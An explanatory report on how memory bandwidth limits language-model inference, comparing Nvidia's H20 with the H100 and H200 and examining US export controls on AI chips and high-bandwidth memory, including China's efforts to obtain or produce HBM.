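# Memory bandwidth and AI chip export controls: high-bandwidth memory, the H20 and inference

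## Why memory limits how fast a chip can run a language model

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China through export controls, which require sellers to get the government's permission before shipping certain goods abroad. Officials have decided which chips need permission mostly by computing power, the number of calculations a chip can perform per second. That is a reasonable measure for training, the process of building a model, but it is much less suited to inference, which means running the finished model to produce output. A chip that generates text has to read the model out of its memory over and over, and it often finishes the calculations long before the next data arrive. Its speed then depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can move to and from memory per second. Nvidia's H20, designed to fit under the computing limits, has more bandwidth than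 the restricted H100, at 4.0 terabytes per second (TB/s) against 3.4, according to Somala in *Ban the H20*.

### What the 2023 limits measure

In October 2023, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, revised the limits to their current form, which is based on two numbers (BIS, 2023).

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation and summed over all the processing units on the chip. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, so a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has the same TPP, 4,800, as one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. If a chip can do both, the higher result counts. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) gives the H100's peak rate as 1,979 trillion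 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimeters, where only logic circuitry with modern, non-planar transistors counts toward the area. BIS added it to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit with a larger number of smaller chips. A data center chip falls under the controls if it fits any row of this table:

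| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Sellers of controlled chips must apply to BIS for a license before shipping them to China and a number of other destinations. For China, the 2023 rule set a presumption of denial, a policy of refusing applications unless there is a special reason to grant them. Sellers of lower-tier chips could instead notify BIS and ship if it raised no objection within 25 days.

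Neither number takes memory into account. BIS said it set the thresholds to catch chips useful for training advanced AI, which makes the omission easier to understand. A weaker entry on the control list does count the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, but it explicitly excludes traffic to volatile memory, the kind that AI chips use. Later measures do consider memory bandwidth. In a January 2026 rule, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) made it one of the conditions for a more lenient review of license applications.

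### How stacking gives memory its bandwidth

In an ordinary computer, the main memory (dynamic random access memory, or DRAM) sits on separate chips and connects to the processor through fairly narrow channels on the motherboard. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also uses DRAM, but manufacturers stack several dies (pieces of silicon circuitry) and connect them with tiny vertical wires called through-silicon vias. A logic die at the bottom of the stack manages data transfer with the processor. The stack sits right beside the processor on a shared piece of silicon called the interposer, and this short distance allows far more parallel connections than a motherboard does.

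High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gets its bandwidth from its large number of connections. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, has 1,024 pins that each carry up to 6.4 gigabits per second, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). That makes 819 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per stack. A standard DDR5 memory module has far fewer connections of the same speed and reaches 51 GB/s. The H100 has five stacks and a total bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), somewhat less than five times the maximum for one stack. HBM4, new in 2026, has twice as many pins per stack and reaches about 2 TB/s.

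Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing speed. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit computing rate of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, according to Ma and Patterson. The problem is older than AI chips. William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" for it in 1994, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

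Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference begins with prefill, in which the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. The next stage is decode, in which the chip must produce the remaining tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it.

At every decode step, the chip must read two sets of data. The first is the weights, the billions of numbers the model learned in training. They are far too large for the fast memory on the processor itself. (Cerebras and Groq, two companies that tried to build AI chips without external DRAM, both had to add it later.) So the weights stay in HBM, and the chip reads them again for each new token.

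The other is the KV cache. To choose the next token, the model compares it with every earlier token, using two lists of numbers per earlier token, a "key" and a "value", at each of its layers. Recomputing them at every step would be wasteful, so the chip stores them. The cache takes up

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

for each token, where a KV head is one of several sets of keys and values that the model keeps side by side, and the head dimension is the length of each list. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, that comes to 327,680 bytes per token at 16 bits, as Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates. A single conversation of 128,000 tokens needs about 42 GB.

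Operators get more from each reading of the weights by batching, which means serving several requests in the same step. The chip reads the weights once for the whole batch, but it has to read a separate cache for each request.

### How long a decode step takes

These pieces give a simple lower bound on the time of one decode step:

$$t \geq \max\left(\frac{W + B \times K}{M},\ \frac{2 \times P \times B}{C}\right)$$

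Here $W$ is the size of the weights in bytes, $B$ the batch size, $K$ the KV-cache bytes per request, $M$ the memory bandwidth, $P$ the number of parameters (individual weights) and $C$ the operations per second. The factor of 2 counts the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter takes part in per token. The first term is the time for reading and the second the time for calculating. The step is memory-bound if reading takes longer and compute-bound if calculating does.

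A dense model uses all its weights for every token. With 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, the weights take up 70 GB. An H100 reads memory at 3.35 TB/s, so reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds, which allows about 48 tokens per second for a single user, ignoring the KV cache. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the chip could produce about 14,000 tokens per second if arithmetic were the only limit.

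Each extra request in the batch adds 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic and, leaving out the cache, no reading. Arithmetic and reading take the same time at about 295 requests. The H100 can perform 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and each byte of weights requires only two operations per request, which gives the same number. A chip with half the computing power could do this job nearly as fast up to the smaller batch size at which its own arithmetic and reading times are equal.

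Once the KV cache is counted, an H100 cannot get near 295 requests at a time. It has 80 GB of memory, and the weights leave 10 GB for the cache, enough for about 61,000 tokens at 8 bits. That holds 29 requests of 2,048 tokens each, or one of 32,768. With 29 requests, the chip spends 24 milliseconds per step reading memory and 2 on arithmetic.

More chips would solve the shortage of space, but only part of the bandwidth problem. Adding a request to the batch adds $K$ bytes of reading and $2P$ operations of arithmetic, and for this model the extra reading takes longer than the extra arithmetic once the cache of a request passes about 237 MB. That is roughly 1,450 tokens, or a couple of pages of text. If requests are longer than that on average, no batch size makes decode compute-bound. (The formula ignores the arithmetic of attention, the comparison with earlier tokens, which would move the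 threshold by a few percent.)

### What measurements show

The formula is idealized, but *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) profiled a real chip, an H100, running models small enough to leave room for large batches. Going from 1 request to 256 raised the output of a 2.7-billion-parameter model only about 34-fold, from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second. The profiles suggest that memory causes this kind of plateau, which earlier work had often attributed to a lack of computing power. During attention, the chip spent more than half its cycles waiting for data.

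*SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, found that decode used around 80% of the available bandwidth on average, while the main arithmetic units were active less than 30% of the time. When the batch grew from 4 requests to 258, attention went from using 28% of the available bandwidth to 92%, but the number of operations per byte stayed at about 4. These experiments used an H100 variant with only 1.62 TB/s of bandwidth, half the usual amount, so it reaches the memory limit sooner. This hardly matters for attention, because even a standard H100 needs far more than 4 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy.

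In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user at a time. In the main test, an H100 achieved 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the L4, a cheap chip with less than a tenth of the bandwidth, achieved 81%. Part of the reason is that the host computer takes a fixed time to launch each small piece of work, and on a fast chip that delay makes up a larger share of the step. Removing most of the delay sped up the H100 by 26%, which still left it far short of the limit set by its bandwidth. The 48 tokens per second in the example is therefore an upper limit, and doubling a chip's bandwidth won't necessarily double its speed. *Inference Arithmetic* also puts large real-world deployments of Llama 70B at 20 to 50% of their theoretical peak throughput.

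### Where computing power still counts

Prefill is the clearest exception. The chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, so it reads the weights once for all of them, and prompt length has the same effect as batch size does in decode. In the example above, prefill becomes compute-bound for prompts longer than about 295 tokens. A chip with little computing power will therefore be slow to start answering a long prompt, however good its memory is. In the 2025 profiles, prefill took 5% of the time or less, but those requests had only 161 tokens of input and 338 of output. Prefill would take a larger share of the time when summarizing a long report. Operators often run prefill and decode on separate servers, which lets them use different chips for each.

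Large batches also make computing power more important relative to memory bandwidth, at least for short requests. Enlarging the batch slows responses for every user, which matters when users are waiting but not for overnight jobs.

Mixture-of-experts models divide much of the network into "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). For a single user, the chips therefore read 37 GB per step at 8 bits instead of 671. In a big batch this reduction mostly disappears, because different requests need different experts and the chips end up reading nearly all of them. The arithmetic per request stays small, so the crossover in the formula, again without the cache, rises from 295 requests to more than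 5,000. Such a model also has to be spread over many chips, and the links between them can become the bottleneck. Zhao and colleagues calculated that with 400-gigabit network links, communication alone would cap DeepSeek-V3 at about 67 tokens per second per user.

DeepSeek's other main innovation, multi-head latent attention, shrinks the cache. It compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers, the latent vector, and the chip stores little else. The model learns the compression during training, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the method's performance as comparable to that of standard attention. The cache takes up 70 KB per token at 16 bits, compared with 328 KB for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. It is therefore 79 to 86% smaller than the caches of these two models, which already reduce the cache by sharing keys and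 values between heads. Somala puts the reduction at over 90%, presumably relative to a less efficient baseline.

With a smaller cache, the chip reads less data per token and can fit more requests in memory, and both bring decode closer to being compute-bound. Somala argues that this holds for short and medium contexts, but that long ones remain memory-bound even with latent attention. That seems plausible, since the cache still grows with every token. Demand is also moving toward longer contexts. Ma and Patterson note that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, put more strain on memory.

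## What the H20 can do despite its low computing power

Nvidia made the H20 by cutting the H100's computing power by 85% and giving it slightly more memory than the original. This table combines the H20 specifications in *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) with those that the cloud provider DataCrunch lists for the H100 and its successor, the H200:

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
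| Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 2,368 | about 15,800 | about 15,800 |
| Performance density | about 2.9 | about 19.4 | about 19.4 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |

The densities assume that all three chips use the same 814-square-millimeter die. The controls don't cover a data center chip with a TPP below 2,400 and a density below 3.2. The H20 meets both conditions, but its TPP is only about 1% below the limit. At a TPP of 2,400, the density limit drops to 1.6, so a slightly faster H20 would have needed a license.

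### Where the H100 overtakes it

For the 70-billion-parameter model in the step-time example, the H20 reads the weights in 17.5 milliseconds, which allows 57 tokens per second for a single user, against 48 on the H100. But each request takes 0.47 milliseconds of arithmetic on the H20, compared with 0.07 on the H100. This limits the H20 to about 2,100 tokens per second at any batch size, while the H100 can reach about 14,000.

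Ignoring the KV cache, the H20 becomes compute-bound at 37 simultaneous requests. It remains faster than the H100 up to about 44 requests, because the H100 still takes 21 milliseconds to read the weights. At 100 requests, the H100 produces 4,800 tokens per second, while the H20 is still limited to 2,100.

The cache moves this crossover in the H20's favor. With 2,048 tokens per request, stored at 8 bits, the H100 overtakes at 56 requests. Beyond roughly 9,700 tokens per request it never does, because each added request then costs the H100 more reading time than it costs the H20 arithmetic time. (Counting the arithmetic of attention, which the formula leaves out, raises that threshold to around 12,000 tokens.)

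The H20 also has more memory than the H100. After loading the weights, it has 26 GB left for the cache, enough for 77 requests of 2,048 tokens. A single H100 runs out of space at 29 requests, well before the crossover. When both chips are full, the H20 produces about 70% more tokens in total, though each user gets 27 per second instead of 42. Spreading the model over several H100s solves the space problem, and the H100 is then far ahead again for short requests in big batches. The H200 outperforms the H20 at every batch size.

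### The claim that it is 20% faster

Many arguments for restricting the H20 cite a figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In November 2023, before mass production had begun, Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. They did not specify a model, batch size or latency target. Somala more carefully puts the H20's advantage at 20% higher peak tokens per second and 25% lower latency between tokens, at low batch sizes. By April 2025, the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) was calling the H20 20% faster at inference without mentioning batch size.

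The number is about right when there are few users. The H20 has 19% more bandwidth than the H100, so by the formula it should be 19% faster as long as both chips are memory-bound. The latency figure is harder to explain, since cutting the time per token by 25% would take a third more bandwidth. TechNode's *Nvidia may earn 12 billion from shipping one million H20 AI chips* (2024) put the H20's performance at less than 15% of the H100's, which is the ratio of their computing power. Neither number is a good measure of the chip's performance in general.

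Few tests compare the H20 and H100 directly on the same job. A post on BestHub, a weaker source than the engineering reports below, describes a test of Llama 2 13B at 16-bit precision with a batch size of 16. Averaged over three combinations of input and output length, a single H20 was 1.1 times as fast as an H100. The H20 generated tokens faster but took longer to produce the first one. This fits the formula, under which both chips are memory-bound during decode at this batch size.

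### Measurements on large models

Zhang, Zhang and their co-authors run inference at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that operates H20s at large scale. They served DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, using eight H20s for each prefill server and 16 for each decode unit. With inputs of 4,096 tokens, a server of eight chips processed 16,500 input tokens per second or generated 5,700 output tokens per second.

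For comparison, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second for a server of eight H100s. The H100 server was thus 3.2 times as fast at prefill and 3.9 times as fast at decode, the stage supposed to suit the H20. Both tests used SGLang, open-source serving software that LMSYS publishes work on, but the comparison is rough because the H100 test used inputs of only 2,000 tokens and the two teams tuned their systems separately. Still, a gap that large is hard to reconcile with a general 20% advantage for the H20.

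Ant's service tiers show how the H20 runs into its compute limit:

| Tier | Maximum time per token | Requests per chip | Output tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 30 ms | 12 | 423 |
| Pro | 50 ms | 32 | 675 |
| Base | 70 ms | 48 | 714 |

Going from 32 requests to 48 adds 50% more users but only 6% more output. Zhang and colleagues say output levels off because of both computation and communication between chips.

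Their experiments with speculative decoding give more direct evidence that computing power is a limit. In this technique, a small module guesses the next few tokens, and the full model checks the guesses in a single step. Checking takes extra arithmetic but relatively little extra reading from memory. With one request per chip, guessing more tokens at a time raised output from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With 32 requests per chip, it lowered output from 675 to 554, because the chip no longer had spare computing power to check guesses that turned out wrong.

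DeepSeek's compressed cache probably makes this worse for the H20 because it brings decode closer to being compute-bound. When Ant's engineers sped up the attention arithmetic by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, output at 56 requests per chip rose by 17%. But Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek itself has run inference more efficiently on the H20 because of the chip's memory. Both can be true, depending on request length and how many users share a chip.

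The H20's best result comes from serving a single user who wants answers as fast as possible. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters running on a later version of the H20 with 141 GB of memory. One server generated up to 271 tokens per second, against a reported 383.7 on Nvidia's much newer B300. The B300 was therefore 1.42 times as fast, with 1.67 times the bandwidth and about 46 times the computing power for the number formats used. The two systems were tuned separately, so the exact speed ratio doesn't mean much, but it is clearly closer to the bandwidth ratio than to the computing power ratio.

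At that speed, the server can handle few other users. With a context of a million tokens, it had space for only one request. Spreading the model over two servers made room for four, but lowered single-user speed to between 150 and 174 tokens per second. Long prompts also take a while to process. Four servers with 32 H20s between them took 43.7 seconds to process a million tokens before the answer could begin.

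### Pairing the H20 with a faster chip

According to *HAWK* (2026), many commercial services run prefill and decode on separate servers, and buying a different chip for each stage can save money because prefill uses little of a chip's expensive memory bandwidth. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) found that prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens used over 70% of the computing power of Nvidia's older A100, while prompts of 16,000 tokens used less than 1% of its memory bandwidth.

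An operator with only H20s has to use many of them for prefill, even though it is the job they are worst at. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, estimated how many would be needed for a model with a trillion parameters, prompts averaging 27,000 tokens and answers of 1,024 tokens. With 96 H20s in groups of eight, the best arrangement used nine of the twelve groups for prefill.

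The researchers then replaced 32 of the H20s with H200s and sent them only the prompts longer than 19,400 tokens. Five of the eight remaining groups of H20s could now work on decode. Total throughput rose by 54%, and the average wait for the first token fell from 4.4 to 2.2 seconds. But H200s cost more, and at equal cost the gain was about 15%. These results come from a throughput model based on measured timings, so a live service might do worse. Sending every prompt to the H200s raised throughput by only 16%, because prefill could not keep up with the decode chips.

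ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has also split the work within decode. Attention needs bandwidth, while the expert layers become limited by computing power if they receive enough requests at once. In *MegaScale-Infer*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran attention on H20s and the experts on L40S chips, which have less than a quarter of the H20's bandwidth but more than twice its computing power. At the prices they list, an H20 provides 3.4 times as much bandwidth per dollar as an H800, a version of the H100 made for China before the H20, but less than half as much computing power per dollar.

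The mixed system generated up to 1.86 times as many tokens per dollar as TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own serving software, did on H20s alone. Part of that gain comes from better software, since Zhu and colleagues' software outperformed TensorRT-LLM by a factor of 1.28 to 1.9, depending on the model, even on a cluster with only one type of chip.

The drawback of splitting prefill from decode is that the KV cache must be sent from one chip to the other. For prompts of 32,000 tokens, one server running MiniMax-M2.5, a model with conventional attention, produces about 60 gigabits of cache per second, according to *Prefill-as-a-Service*. Newer models that use full attention in only some of their layers produce far less. In tests with the two stages in different data centers, *PDD* (2026) found that the transfer took up 43 to 56% of the total response time. In a simulation in *inference-fleet-sim* (2026),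 splitting saved 35 to 46%, but not for services that must start answering within 100 milliseconds.

For China, the larger difficulty is getting a compute-rich chip to pair with the H20. The H200 is far above the computing limits, and the L40S, with a TPP of about 5,800, is also above them. Restricting these chips also makes the H20 less useful, at least for buyers who have no other source of computing power.

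### How many H20s China has

Nvidia began shipping the H20 in February 2024. That July, SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would sell over one million H20s in 2024, worth more than $12 billion, according to TechNode. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had produced over a million in the previous nine months. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI chip sales, cites a similar Reuters figure of about one million shipped in 2024. These are all analysts' estimates, and they may not be independent.

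H20 orders then grew. In April 2025, IFP wrote that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, citing a report in The Information. The often quoted figure of 1.3 million chips comes from dividing that sum by an average price of about $12,000. Most of these chips had probably not been delivered when the US government began requiring licenses for the H20 that April. Epoch AI lists $4.6 billion in H20 sales for spring 2025, or about 400,000 chips at its assumed prices.

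A million H20s have as much computing power as 150,000 H100s but as much memory bandwidth as 1.2 million, so how useful they are depends on the task.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, has made almost the opposite trade-off. Its Ascend 910C comes close to the H100's specifications on paper, so it has several times the H20's computing power, but its bandwidth is lower than the H20's, at 3.2 TB/s. In practice, DeepSeek's researchers found that it delivered 60% of the H100's performance, as McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

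Huawei's September 2025 roadmap includes two new chips for 2026. The Ascend 950PR, meant for prefill and recommendation systems, has 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth. The 950DT, meant for decode and training, has 4.0 TB/s, the same as the original H20. Huawei is thus making separate chips for different stages of inference, and a chip like the 950PR could in principle be paired with the H20 to supply the computing power that the H20 lacks. Huawei plans nothing with more bandwidth than the H200 until the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027.

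Supply is the other constraint. For 2026, McGuire assumes that Huawei will make one million chips, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, or two million in an aggressive scenario. One million would have 60 to 90% of the total bandwidth of the million H20s from 2024, depending on the mix of 950 models, and two million would have more than the H20s.

These are assumptions, and analysts disagree about what Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can produce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies per year if it used all its capacity for them. But for 2025, SemiAnalysis expected up to 1.5 million dies and only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because Huawei was short of the high-bandwidth memory needed to complete them.

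## The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory

Huawei is short of memory partly because of a rule that BIS issued in December 2024. Until then, US limits on AI chips applied to processors, and Chinese chip designers that were not under sanctions could buy HBM stacks abroad for their own chips. Three companies dominate the supply. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung earned 50% and 33% of the world's HBM revenue, and the US company Micron earned 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

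### What the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added paragraph 3A090.c to the control-list entry that already covered AI chips in two tiers. The new paragraph covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimeter. To calculate the density, an exporter divides the stack's bandwidth by its area. If the stack comes in a package, the exporter uses the package's bandwidth and area instead.

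An HBM3 stack has a bandwidth of 819 GB/s. If it measures 10 by 11 millimeters, its bandwidth density is 819 ÷ 110, or about 7.4 GB/s per square millimeter, nearly four times the threshold of 2. The exact area hardly matters, because the stack would have to cover 410 square millimeters, half the area of the H100's processor die, to get down to the threshold. HBM3E, the next generation, reaches 1.2 TB/s per stack, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), and would have to cover 600 square millimeters. BIS wrote that every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold.

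BIS based the threshold on bandwidth density rather than total bandwidth so that designers could not get around the rule by using more, smaller stacks. It had added performance density to the chip limits for much the same reason. The rule also covers memory that departs from the industry's HBM standards if it is above the threshold.

Exporters need a license to send such memory to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, or to a company based in one of them, even if that company takes delivery elsewhere. BIS presumes it will deny the license, but presumes approval if the memory is for a foreign company's operations in these countries. Exporters cannot use the notification procedure for lower-tier chips to ship HBM, because BIS worried that buyers would divert the memory into chips for training advanced models.

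Less advanced memory can qualify for an exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows shipments without a license if the density is below 3.3. For a stack of 110 square millimeters, that means less than 363 GB/s, under half the bandwidth of HBM3. There are several other conditions:

- The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country, and no parent company in China or another embargoed country.
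- The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly. Sales to distributors do not qualify.
- The memory must go straight to the site that packages it with the processor, and this can't be a Chinese plant that also makes advanced chips.
- With narrow exceptions, the finished chip must stay below the computing limits.

A packaging company from the United States or an allied country then has to confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other packaging company must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the stacks in them. If the count is off by more than 1%, the exporter has to resolve the discrepancy before shipping anything more to that designer or packaging site. A Chinese designer can use the exception unless another rule bars it from receiving the memory.

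### How the rule reaches South Korea

Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean companies, so BIS relies on a foreign direct product rule to control their sales. Under such rules, the United States claims jurisdiction over goods that companies abroad make with American technology, software or tools. BIS introduced the rule for advanced computing in 2022 and extended it in December 2024 to high-bandwidth memory classified under 3A090.c.

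A memory maker would struggle to escape this by avoiding American equipment. In explaining a related provision of the same rule, BIS wrote that US tools are so common in chip plants that it presumes any integrated circuit was made with at least one of them. A stack that Samsung makes in South Korea and sells to a Chinese company therefore needs an American license.

### Memory that comes with a processor

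BIS called HBM critical to both training and inference, but the control had the narrower purpose of helping to "slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production". Chinese AI chips depended on imported HBM. BIS was concerned with HBM shipped as a separate product, and considered the controls on a chip sufficient for memory already built into it.

Under a technical note, entry 3A090.c "does not cover co-packaged integrated circuits with both HBM and logic" as long as "the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". Such a chip needs a license if it exceeds the limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, regardless of its memory. A memory stack still counts as HBM if the logic chip attached to it serves only as its control interface.

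The H20 was just below the computing limits, so Nvidia could keep shipping it to China until the license requirement of April 2025, even though its memory would have needed a license if exported on its own. The H20's 4.0 TB/s of bandwidth requires at least five stacks at 819 GB/s each, so the roughly one million H20s that Nvidia shipped in 2024 brought about five million stacks or more into China. Allowing these shipments fits a rule meant to stop Huawei and its competitors from building their own chips better than it fits one meant to limit Chinese inference.

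### Stockpiling before the deadline

The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM controls until December 31. In that month, Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million Samsung stacks, probably worth over $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers. Huawei and Baidu had already stockpiled 6 million over nine months when the US government was signaling that controls were coming.

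AI Frontiers estimates that these stockpiles would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. That is 13 million stacks divided by the eight in each chip, with no production losses. At the 70% packaging yield that the same article assumes for chips with Chinese memory, the number drops to 1.1 million. Even this is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' expectation that a shortage of HBM would limit Huawei to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. Perhaps much of the memory went to other companies, or the purchases were smaller than the reports suggest.

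### HBM attached to weak processors

The exclusion for co-packaged chips also gave buyers a way to get restricted memory into China. According to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors in late 2024 and early 2025. The packages looked like chips below the computing limits, but their value was in the memory. SemiAnalysis judged that the problem was under control because the companies' revenues had returned to normal.

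The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* describes a smuggling technique that has begun to spread. According to Stan's (2026) summary of the investigation, *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*, a broker in Shenzhen put the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The summary also reports that Huawei told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some of them to find the memory themselves.

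It is unclear how much memory enters China this way. The investigation relies heavily on anonymous dealers, and TechRadar, which Stan quotes, pointed out that it reports no shipment volumes or seizures. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. But two people told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers increasingly look for HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more.

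The exclusion probably doesn't apply to such packages. It requires processing to be the dominant function, which is hard to argue for a processor that no data center would buy. But the note does not define "dominant function", and a customs officer can't easily tell what a package is for. Clearer wording would help, though someone would still have to check the shipments.

### What China can make itself

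China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), earned 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 but came late to HBM. At the start of the year, it was making a generation of HBM that South Korean companies first produced in 2016, according to AI Frontiers. In July, TechNews' *記憶體三大原廠鬆口氣？* (2026) reported, citing the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, that CXMT's filing for a stock market listing included no investment in HBM equipment. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* then reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E.

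The two people who spoke to Reuters in October put CXMT's yield, the share of its output that meets specifications, at 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them said that in tests CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months.

In early December, several outlets reported that mass production had begun. According to 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026), they relied on a Morgan Stanley research note in which the bank dates the start to November and estimates a yield of about 40%, rising to 50–70% by the second quarter of 2027. 林 (2026) notes in *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* that the Japanese bank Nomura estimated only about 25% after final testing.

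The banks may be measuring different things. HardverFokusz.hu reports yields of 30% for making the memory dies and 70% for the later steps, which multiply to roughly the 20% it reports overall. If Morgan Stanley's 40% counted only the dies, the same 70% yield in the later steps would reduce it to 28%, close to Nomura's estimate.

Either way, the quantities are still small. Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year* on November 25 that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. AI Frontiers guessed in February that China would make about 7 million units in 2026, mostly HBM3 and enough for 600,000 AI chips. That guess now looks far too high. According to 林, Morgan Stanley expects enough Chinese HBM3E in 2027 for about 800,000 AI chips, which would leave more than 80% of the AI chips China ships without it. CXMT has delayed completing its HBM stacking and packaging plant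 in Shanghai from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

Huawei ships HBM under its own name, but Downing notes that it has not named its source. In February 2027, Huawei will present a custom design with 4,096 data connections, four times as many as HBM3, at a major chip conference. The conference accepts only designs that researchers have built and measured, but 李 (2026) cautions in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* that a conference paper doesn't mean a company can mass-produce the design.

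### Do the controls slow China down?

For now, the controls seem to be limiting China's supply of high-bandwidth memory. Reuters reports that CXMT is starting production even though it must discard or rework most of its output, because Chinese AI chipmakers can't get enough memory elsewhere. Huawei and three other Chinese companies have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50% as memory costs complicated their plans to expand. A global shortage is also raising prices. Morgan Stanley estimates that the world's DRAM supply falls about 17% short of demand this year, so memory would be expensive in China even without the controls. But the shortage alone would not explain why Chinese buyers turn to unofficial channels and pay several times more there.

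The same shortage helps CXMT. Its HBM3E is slower than SK Hynix's, and one of Reuters' sources expects it to cost more than comparable foreign products. If Chinese chip designers could import HBM freely, few would want CXMT's. The controls give CXMT customers who have little choice, and production gives it the experience it needs to improve. Low initial yields are normal in this industry. 快科技 reported that Samsung and SK Hynix started HBM3E production in 2024 with yields of only 10 to 20%.

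It is harder to say how much of the Chinese effort is a response to the rule. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, possibly before the controls existed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security described self-sufficiency in chips as a decades-old Chinese goal. The rule more likely made an existing project urgent and profitable than started it.

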